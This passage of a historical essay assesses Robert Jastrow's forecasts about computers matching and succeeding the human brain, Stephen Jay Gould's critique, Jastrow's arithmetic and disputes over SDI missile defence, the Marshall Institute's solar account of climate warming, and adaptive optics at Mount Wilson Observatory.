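He started from a difference in speed. The human brain had not grown in 100,000 years, and a skull of fixed size can hold only so much wiring. Computer power had increased tenfold every eight years since 1946. If P is power relative to 1946 and t is the year, then

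P = 10^((t − 1946)/8)

This gives a 10,000-fold increase by 1978 and a millionfold increase by 1994, or about 33% a year. Jastrow expected silicon to begin matching the brain's compactness and reasoning power in the 1990s.

In the 1977 article, Jastrow estimated that the brain stores between 10 billion and 100 billion items of information in a tenth of a cubic foot and runs on 25 watts. The most powerful computers of the time held a few million items in immediately accessible memory, used about 100,000 watts and filled hundreds of cubic feet. A computer with the brain's capacity would need a billion watts, cost around $10 billion and fill most of the Empire State Building.

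He thought that bubble memory, a new device that stores data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film, would shrink this machine to a suite of offices by about 1981, and that two more generations of computers would shrink it to the size of a desk by about 1997. He reached that date by counting on bubble memory for a thousandfold improvement, as much as three ordinary generations. His rule of growth alone gives a later date. Going from 100,000 watts to a billion implies a gap of 10,000, or four tenfold steps. At seven or eight years a step, starting from the machine that GISS installed in 1973, that would take until some time between 2001 and 2005, and the resulting machine would still fill a room.

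Jastrow knew that brains and computers differed in how their memories were connected, as well as in size. A brain cell may connect to as many as 100,000 others, so remembering one thing brings up many related things. He compared a computer's memory to a wall of pigeonholes with no links between them. His solution was to put memory and processing on the same chip, so that a search for a name in one memory cell could extend to neighbouring cells holding anything connected with that name.

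He also answered people who said that machines lack drives, arguing that programmers could supply them, as nature had supplied ours. His example was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned faster once Samuel made it look further ahead whenever it was losing. According to Jastrow, it later beat a champion who had not lost to a human for eight years. This account makes the program sound stronger than it was. The player, Robert Nealey, won a rematch, and both contestants for the 1966 world title beat a later version.

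Jastrow predicted that this progress would first lead to a partnership between humans and machines. Programmers would spend perhaps twenty years teaching each machine, until it resembled someone with a new PhD, strong in reasoning but short of experience. People would contribute intuition, provide electricity and spare parts, and handle the machines' reproduction, while the machines would help run a society that had become too complicated for people to manage alone. Jastrow took the idea of a union between two interdependent species from John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth.

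But Jastrow did not expect the partnership to last long. He saw no natural limit to machine intelligence, and the history of life suggested to him that a more intelligent species would follow ours. In the Time essay he wrote that only a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist" would assume this species had to be our flesh-and-blood descendant. In *The Enchanted Loom* he added that a person might transfer the contents of his mind into a machine and so escape death.

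Jastrow's timing is odd, because he expected machines to begin to match the brain in the 1990s but the new species to take about a million years to evolve. At a rate of tenfold every eight years, computers would improve more than a trillionfold in a century. He seems to have taken the 1990s date from engineering and the million years from fossils without reconciling them. The discrepancy hardly affected his next point, because many planets are billions of years older than the Earth, and any life on them would have had time to make the change at either speed.

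Jastrow mostly welcomed the prospect of intelligent machines, though some of his lines sound like warnings. He ended the 1977 article with a remark by Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, that with luck the machines might keep us as pets. But in a 1978 interview with *Penthouse*, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them, Are A Newly Emerging*, he said he expected the machines to have a sense of beauty beyond what we can imagine and perhaps emotions of their own. Asked whether they would triumph, he said yes, as the mammals had over the dinosaurs, and called it "the next stage of perfection". He did not discuss how people might keep control of such machines, or whether they should try.

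### Gould's review of *The Enchanted Loom*

*The Enchanted Loom* takes its title from the physiologist Charles Sherrington's image of the waking brain. Most of the book is a history of life and the brain, and fewer than thirty pages are about computers. Kirkus Reviews praised Jastrow's gift for condensing a subject but complained that he presented as fact many points that specialists still disputed.

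Gould's April 1982 review was much harsher about the biology than about the machines. He agreed that wit and insight might need only a very large number of well-connected circuits. He pointed out that adding more of something can change its nature, since water at 50 °C is not half boiling. He called the forecast "provocative and conceivably correct in outline", though others had made it before.

He first objected to Jastrow's use of evolution as evidence about computers. Even if life had always moved towards greater intelligence, it did so through reproduction and natural selection. Computers do not reproduce, so we cannot infer the direction of industrial change with certainty from that of biological change.

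The second was that life has no such direction. Most multicellular animals are insects, which have thrived without becoming more intelligent, and for five-sixths of the history of life the only organisms were bacteria and blue-green algae, which changed little in appearance. Jastrow had called this "some three billion years of invisible progress". He had also written that monkeys had finished evolving 30 million years ago, while apes continued to evolve. Gould replied that there are more than a hundred species of monkey and about five of ape, and that the little talapoin monkey has a larger brain for its body size than any ape. Human ancestry depended on accidents, and would have ended if the primates had died out with the dinosaurs.

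Gould also listed some plain errors in Jastrow's work. The first fishes did not have jointed bones in their fins, and there is no reliable evidence that Byron and Cromwell had five-pound brains. The earliest australopithecines, small-brained relatives of early humans, did not have brains twice as large as an ape's after correction for body size.

Gould spent longer on the claim that animals tend to grow larger over the generations because large ones are safer from attack. Biologists call this tendency Cope's rule and had not agreed on an explanation. In the best study he knew, of fossil clams, one-sixth of the lineages grew larger and the rest stayed the same size. Random change could produce such a pattern if the ancestors were small, since they would have more room to grow than to shrink.

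The same reasoning offers an answer to Jastrow's question about direction. Life began with no intelligence, so the intelligence of the smartest animals could rise over time even if that of the typical creature did not. Gould later made a similar argument about complexity in *Full House* (1996). He also corrected Jastrow's suggestion that Darwin had explained humans by chance alone. Mutations are random, but selection keeps the useful ones, much as a monkey at a typewriter would eventually produce the *Aeneid* if it could keep each correct letter.

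Gould was right about the biology, and his criticism removes most of the reason for thinking that a successor is inevitable. It weakens the forecast for the next few decades less, because that forecast depended on the growth of computing. Gould himself thought that the arrival of such machines would be a real break in the history of intelligence and might lead to our oblivion.

### How the dated predictions turned out

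Jastrow's growth rule held up well, though its estimates were a little low. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 had a peak speed of about 160 million calculations a second, and the fastest machine of 1994 managed about 170 billion. Speed therefore increased a thousandfold in 18 years, compared with about 180-fold under Jastrow's rule.

He was wrong about the inventions that would produce it. Bubble memory went on sale in the late 1970s, but disks and ordinary memory chips improved so quickly that most manufacturers had dropped it by the mid-1980s. He had also expected computers built from Josephson junctions, very fast superconducting switches that work only close to absolute zero, to reach the market in the 1980s. In 1983, IBM abandoned its project to build one.

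A typical home computer in 1997 had a disk that held 20 or 30 billion bits. If one of Jastrow's items is a bit, a desk-sized machine matched his figure for the brain's memory by the date he forecast, although its fast working memory was about a hundred times smaller. His figure was probably much too low. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections between cells, and if each stores even one bit, the brain's capacity is at least a thousand times his estimate.

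Jastrow expected the partnership to begin around 2000, which did not fit his own plan for educating the machines. A machine built in 1997 and taught for twenty years would have finished in 2017. Machines that could reason somewhat like his new PhD arrived in the 2020s. They got their web of associations mainly from software, using neural networks that learn in months from enormous collections of text.

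In 1978 Jastrow said that television broadcasts had already passed about fifty stars like the Sun and that we would receive an answer from another civilisation within 15 or 20 years, but none came. A signal from 1951, when *I Love Lucy* began, could have brought a reply by 1998 only from a star within about 23 light-years. His forecast therefore depended on a civilisation among a few dozen stars listening and answering at once. On PBS in 1995 he still believed that we were not alone, but said he had no proof and called the belief a religious one. He also said that there would be an enormous number of civilisations even if only one planetary system in a billion had intelligent life. At that rate, the chance of finding any among his fifty stars would have been about one in 20 million.

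## Missile defence, climate and the Mount Wilson Observatory, 1981–2008

Jastrow left GISS in 1981 for Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where he was professor of earth sciences. Sources differ on when he first taught there. Dartmouth's alumni magazine counted him among the college's authors in 1979, so he probably held a part-time post before he left New York.

At Dartmouth he wrote increasingly about nuclear weapons. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way of intercepting Soviet missiles in flight, and the resulting research programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Jastrow thought it was a great idea. Two studies published in the spring of 1984 concluded that it would not work. One came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group whose panel included the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist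 Ashton Carter wrote the other for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

That June Jastrow signed a letter to Senator John Warner about errors in Carter's paper. The other signatories were Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and William Nierenberg, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The same year the three men founded the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington, largely to answer the Union of Concerned Scientists. The institute published reports and briefed journalists and congressional staff.

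### The case for a shield

A White House file, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)*, preserves Jastrow's main article on the subject, which appeared in the monthly *Commentary* in December 1984, and the letters that followed. He described a defence in three layers. Satellites would attack missiles as they rose, other weapons would attack the warheads in space, and interceptors would catch the rest near their targets. If each layer stopped 80%, the share getting through would be

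0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or fewer than one warhead in a hundred. The multiplication works only if a failure in one layer does not make the next layer's job harder. Bethe, Garwin and their colleagues replied that it would, because each missile that survived the first layer would release several warheads among a swarm of decoys.

By April 1985 Jastrow had lowered his standard for missile defence. In Senate testimony preserved in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (5 of 6)*, he said that even a defence that was 60 or 70% effective would be enough. He argued that it would save most American missiles from a first strike, so Soviet leaders would expect retaliation and would not attack. He made the same argument in *How to Make Nuclear Weapons Obsolete* (1985). Critics said that this protected missile silos instead of people, but he thought that anything that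 discouraged an attack protected people too.

Jastrow proposed two layers of "smart bullets", small projectiles that steer themselves into a target, at a cost of about $60 billion. If the defence stopped 80% of missiles, he said, the Soviet Union would have to add 5,600 missiles to its 1,400, at a cost of $2 trillion, to get 1,400 through.

This comparison is much too generous to the defence. It holds only if the same defence would still stop 80% of an attack five times as large, but each bullet works only once. A defence with enough bullets to stop 1,120 of 1,400 missiles would stop roughly 1,120 of a larger number, so the Soviet Union would need about 1,120 more, not 5,600. Elsewhere in the testimony, Jastrow put the cost of a large Soviet missile at $100 million and that of a satellite able to destroy 14 of them at $500 million. On those figures, the extra missiles would cost $112 billion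 and the satellites to stop them $40 billion. The defence would still have an advantage of nearly three to one, the ratio he gave for adding to each side's forces, but not the thirty-three to one of his headline figures.

### How many laser stations?

Jastrow and his critics argued longest about lasers in orbit. A satellite in low orbit cannot hover over the Soviet Union, so most of the fleet is always somewhere else. The number needed is therefore

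N = (M × t) / (T × f)

where M is the number of missiles, t the seconds a laser needs to destroy one, T the seconds available before the missiles burn out, and f the fraction of the fleet within range.

In March 1984 the Union of Concerned Scientists first estimated that the defence would need 2,400 orbiting lasers. Garwin listed the assumptions in *Making nuclear war obsolete*, a set of letters in Physics Today in March 1986. The group assumed 25-megawatt lasers with a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres and mirrors 10 metres wide, orbiting at 1,000 kilometres and spread evenly round the globe. They would fire at targets 3,000 kilometres away and have 100 seconds to destroy 1,400 missiles, each of which could absorb 200 megajoules per square metre.

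At that distance even a perfect mirror spreads the beam over most of a metre, so a laser needs about 6.7 seconds to destroy each missile. One laser can destroy 15 missiles in the time available, so 94 lasers must be in range. Only about 4.3% of an evenly spread fleet would be in range, so the fleet would need about 2,200 lasers, which is close to the panel's figure.

The panel had overestimated the difficulty of the task. Satellites in suitably tilted orbits spend more time over Soviet latitudes, which cuts the number needed by a factor of three. The firing time also increases with the square of the distance, so hitting a missile 1,000 kilometres away requires a ninth of the firing time needed at 3,000 kilometres.

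Jastrow checked the first figure with a polar map and a sheet of celluloid. He marked the Soviet missile fields on the celluloid, pinned it at the North Pole, and turned it to imitate the Earth's rotation under various orbits. After a day or two he concluded that 50 orbits with four satellites in each would be enough. Friends in the weapons laboratories told him that computer studies gave even lower numbers.

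| Laser stations | Whose estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | Union of Concerned Scientists, March 1984 | Even spread over the globe, all targets at 3,000 km |
| 700–800 | Union of Concerned Scientists, April 1984 | Orbits tilted to favour Soviet latitudes |
| 300 | Union of Concerned Scientists, later in 1984 | Shorter firing times at nearer missiles |
| 200 | Jastrow, with map and celluloid | 50 orbits of four satellites |
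| 90 | Livermore laboratory, quoted by Jastrow | Existing missile sites; perhaps 45 in low orbits |
| 79 | Garwin, 1985 | Existing sites, lasers treated as if at zero altitude |
| 964 | Bethe, Garwin and colleagues, 1985 | 3,000 new fast-burning missiles in one place |
| 1,000–2,000 | Garwin, 1986 | 3,000 such missiles in an area the size of Ohio |

Jastrow was right that the first number was far too high. The group that published it corrected it within five weeks, but he complained that they never told Congress how much cheaper the correction made the defence. They had also put the weight of a particle-beam weapon at 40,000 tons, and when he objected that the accelerator needed only about 25, they replied that the aiming magnets would weigh much more than the accelerator. Jastrow noticed that every error made SDI look worse, and suggested that people check a result less carefully when it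 agrees with what they expect. That is a fair point, but he was not much more critical of the low figures from his own side. The Livermore study assumed missiles only half as tough as the administration's own technical panel did.

The last two rows of the table matter more than the dispute over the first. Bethe and his colleagues started from a Livermore figure of 120 lasers for 1,400 missiles launched from one place, with 150 seconds to shoot. They then supposed that the Soviet Union would respond with 3,000 missiles that burned out so quickly that the lasers had only 40 seconds:

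120 × (3,000/1,400) × (150/40) = 964

Jastrow replied that no sensible planner would put all the missiles together, since their warheads would reach American targets at different times and the attack would lose its surprise. He also doubted that the Soviet Union could build such missiles before the next century. Assuming slower missiles spread across the country, he estimated that the defence would need only 88 lasers.

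The two sides disagreed just as much about cost. Bethe's group priced the 3,000 missiles at $50 billion, and Garwin later cited a manufacturer's estimate that left out the silos and crews. Jastrow based his estimate on the cost of the MX, the newest large American missile, and got between $400 billion and $1 trillion. At his price of $1 billion a laser, 964 lasers would cost about as much as his highest figure for the missiles. His claim that the defence would be cheaper therefore depended on his predictions about Soviet behaviour, which could not be tested with the celluloid.

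He also relied on a rule from Los Alamos that the number of lasers needed grows only as the square root of the number of missiles, so that stopping four times as many missiles would take only twice as many lasers. Albert Petschek, a Los Alamos physicist, reported in Physics Today's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986) that he and Bethe had tested this rule and found that the result depended on how fast a laser could switch targets. Four times as many missiles would require about 2.3 to 2.6 times as many lasers if switching took a tenth of a second, and almost four times as many if it took three seconds. The programme's goal was a tenth of a second, but nobody had built a laser weapon of the size needed, let alone one that could turn that quickly.

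### Garwin's review and the fate of SDI

Garwin reviewed Jastrow's book harshly in *Physics Today* in December 1985. One error he alleged was Jastrow's claim that a tenth of an inch of armour on the skin of an SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, would add eight tons and leave it unable to carry any warheads. Garwin answered that the missile would lose only about one warhead, because the lower stage drops away early and takes its armour with it.

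Jastrow was closer to being right on this point. Garwin had put all the armour on the lower stage, whereas the book spread it over the whole missile. Martin Marietta, an aerospace contractor, calculated that armouring the whole missile would mean removing 9.2 of its ten warheads, and Garwin admitted a blunder in his original 1984 calculation. But the contractor also estimated that the Soviet Union could keep four or five warheads by redesigning the upper part of the missile. Garwin added that 1.2 tons of a good carbon coating might absorb the laser's heat, making eight tons of armour unnecessary.

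Jastrow and Garwin also disagreed about whether the satellites would survive an attack. In *Making nuclear weapons obsolete*, a letter in Physics Today in January 1986, Jastrow proposed giving them armour, decoys, guns and fuel for dodging. He expected the cost of reaching orbit to fall by a factor of ten, and perhaps eventually to tens of dollars a pound. Garwin pointed out that the space shuttle was supposed to cost $50 a pound and had cost about $3,000. Reusable rockets have since made launches several times cheaper, but they came decades later than Jastrow hoped and have not lowered the price nearly as far.

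In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need at least another decade of research just to judge whether beam weapons could work. In *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, Gwynne reported that people immediately interpreted the study politically. The Heritage Foundation enlisted Seitz against it in *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (1987). The panel's chairmen, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), replied to two weapons scientists whom Jastrow had thanked in his book. They said the pair's optimistic analysis assumed short ranges, rapid retargeting and very effective beams, and that nobody was close to demonstrating these at full scale.

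Nobody ever put a laser station in orbit. The programme turned to small orbiting interceptors, which the Clinton administration dropped in 1993, after the government had spent about $30 billion. Smart bullets were eventually deployed. Jastrow had cited a June 1984 Army test in which one hit a dummy warhead, although congressional auditors later found that the Army had heated the target and turned it side-on to make it easier to detect. Interceptors of this kind are now based in Alaska and California, but only to stop a small attack. In 2025 President Trump ordered a larger system that would again include interceptors in space.

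Jastrow's political forecast was less accurate than his technical ones. In February 1987 he warned in *National Review* that within five years the Soviet Union would be strong enough to dominate the world without firing a shot, but it broke up in December 1991.

### The Sun and the greenhouse

In 1989 Jastrow, Seitz and Nierenberg published *Scientific Perspectives on the Greenhouse Problem*. They accepted that the Earth had warmed by about half a degree Celsius since 1880, but doubted that carbon dioxide was the main cause. Much of the warming came before 1940, when emissions were fairly low, and temperatures then fell slightly until the 1970s while emissions rose sharply.

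They thought the Sun explained the record better. Sunspot counts had risen and fallen roughly in step with temperature. Carbon-14 in tree rings, which increases when the Sun is quiet, suggested that solar activity also varies in a cycle of about two centuries. They therefore expected the Sun to become less active in the twenty-first century and thought the resulting cooling might offset much of the greenhouse warming.

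Jastrow's old institute had reached the opposite conclusion. In 1981 James Hansen's group at GISS predicted that warming from carbon dioxide would stand out from natural variation by the end of the century. In his 1988 testimony Hansen said he was 99% sure the warming was not a chance fluctuation. The group's 1981 calculation fitted the temperature record best when it included volcanic dust and changes in the Sun as well as carbon dioxide. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway later pointed out that the Marshall Institute reproduced only the part of Hansen's graph that showed carbon dioxide alone.

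The solar explanation also had trouble with the amount of energy involved. Sunlight falls on a disc but warms a whole sphere, and the Earth reflects about 30% of it. A change ΔS in the Sun's output therefore changes the average heating by

ΔF = 0.7 × ΔS/4

Satellites had found that the Sun's output varies by about 0.1% over its eleven-year cycle, or 1.4 watts per square metre, which makes the forcing, ΔF, about 0.24 watts per square metre. If so small a change could warm the Earth by half a degree, then at the same sensitivity doubling carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, would cause about 8 °C of warming, far more than Hansen expected. The founders could attribute the warming to the Sun and still expect little from carbon dioxide only if the Sun had varied much more over the centuries than satellites had observed.

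In its first report, in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) said that the Sun might matter as much as greenhouse gases over a decade, but that over longer periods solar changes reverse while the gases keep accumulating. In its 2021 assessment, with much better measurements, the IPCC estimated that people had warmed the Earth by about 1.07 °C since the late nineteenth century, and that the Sun and volcanoes together had contributed between −0.1 and +0.1 °C. The upper atmosphere has also cooled while the air below has warmed, as expected from greenhouse gases. A brighter Sun would warm both.

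The founders were right that carbon dioxide alone does not explain the pause in warming after 1940. Scientists now attribute the pause mainly to sulphate pollution, which reflected sunlight. A more active Sun probably also contributed a little to the earlier warming. The founders were also partly right about the Sun's future, since the solar cycle that peaked in 2014 was the weakest in about a century. The Earth still kept warming, and 2024 was about 1.5 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century.

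### Why three physicists took this side

Oreskes and Conway gave the best-known explanation in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They argued that the founders were Cold Warriors who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism and exaggerated scientific uncertainty to prevent regulation. They quote a letter in which Jastrow told an oil industry official that people credited the institute's report with the first Bush administration's opposition to carbon taxes.

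William O'Keefe and Jeff Kueter replied for the Marshall Institute that the book attacked the men's integrity instead of their arguments. Nierenberg's son Nicolas and two co-authors also disputed the book's account of a 1983 climate report by a committee his father had chaired. They argued that the report reflected what most of the committee thought.

The letter shows that Jastrow was pleased with the political effect, but it does not prove that he disbelieved the science he published. Political conviction seems a better explanation for the 1989 report than money, because ExxonMobil's known grants to the institute, $715,000 in all, came only between 1998 and 2008. He need not have been dishonest. Jastrow said Bethe's panel went wrong by checking welcome results less carefully, and that explanation fits his own climate work at least as well.

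When the institute closed in 2015, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a larger Washington think tank, took over its missile defence work. The institute's climate work passed to a new group, the CO2 Coalition, which argues that more carbon dioxide is good for the world.

### Sharper images at Mount Wilson

In 1992 Jastrow took charge of the Mount Wilson Institute, which runs the observatory above Los Angeles for the Carnegie Institution. Edwin Hubble had used its 100-inch telescope in the 1920s to show that other galaxies lie far beyond our own. Carnegie had closed the telescope in 1985 to concentrate on observing from Chile, where the skies are darker. City lights obscure faint galaxies but hardly affect work on bright stars, and the air over Mount Wilson is unusually steady.

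Even steady air blurs a star. Light arrives from space as flat waves, but patches of warmer and cooler air delay some parts of each wave more than others. At Mount Wilson this usually smeared a star over half an arcsecond to one arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Without air, the limit would be

θ = 1.22 λ/D

where λ is the wavelength and D the width of the mirror. For red light and a 100-inch mirror, θ is about 0.07 arcseconds.

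Adaptive optics removes much of the blur. A sensor measures how far each part of the incoming light wave lags behind the rest. A computer works out the mirror shape that would cancel these delays, and small pistons bend a thin, flexible mirror into that shape, so the delayed parts travel a shorter path and catch up. The system repeats this many times a second, before the air can change much. It needs a fairly bright star to measure, and the correction works only close to that star in the sky.

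The observatory's 60-inch telescope was the first to receive adaptive optics, in 1992. The system had 69 channels, each correcting a patch of the main mirror less than 20 centimetres across. The military had developed the equipment for SDI, in which a laser on the ground would also have had to shine through moving air, and the National Science Foundation paid to convert it. Its potential resolution was about 0.07 arcseconds, although a mirror of that size could reach this only in blue light. In the mid-1990s the 100-inch telescope received a different, finer system, which made the same resolution possible in red light. On the Moon, 0.07 arcseconds would distinguish features about 130 metres apart, compared with one or two kilometres without correction. Astronomers used the 100-inch system to separate and compare close pairs of stars. Larger telescopes soon had adaptive optics too, so the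 100-inch did not keep its lead for long. During Jastrow's time Georgia State University also built an array of six small telescopes on the mountain, which combine their light to see much finer detail.

### Stars that resembled the Sun

The Marshall Institute also used Mount Wilson's records in its climate argument. Since 1966 astronomers at the observatory had measured light from calcium in the atmospheres of nearby stars. This light brightens when a star is magnetically active. Sallie Baliunas, who ran the project, advised the Marshall Institute and later joined its board.

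In 1990 Sallie Baliunas and Jastrow reported in *Nature* that Sun-like stars seemed to spend about a third of their time in a very quiet state. They compared this to the Maunder Minimum, when sunspots almost vanished in the seventeenth century, and inferred that the Sun could dim by more than satellites had measured. At an ordinary climate sensitivity, a change of about a quarter of a per cent in the Sun's output would account for half a degree of warming. The paper came too late for the Marshall Institute's 1989 report, which had needed such a large solar variation, but the institute used the argument in later publications.

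In 2004 the astronomer Jason Wright showed that the comparison was invalid. Using more accurate distances, he found that nearly all the supposedly quiet "Suns" were older stars that had begun to swell. They were quiet because of their age, so they could not show how often a star like the Sun goes quiet or how much it dims. The observations had ended in 2003, the year Jastrow left the Mount Wilson Institute.
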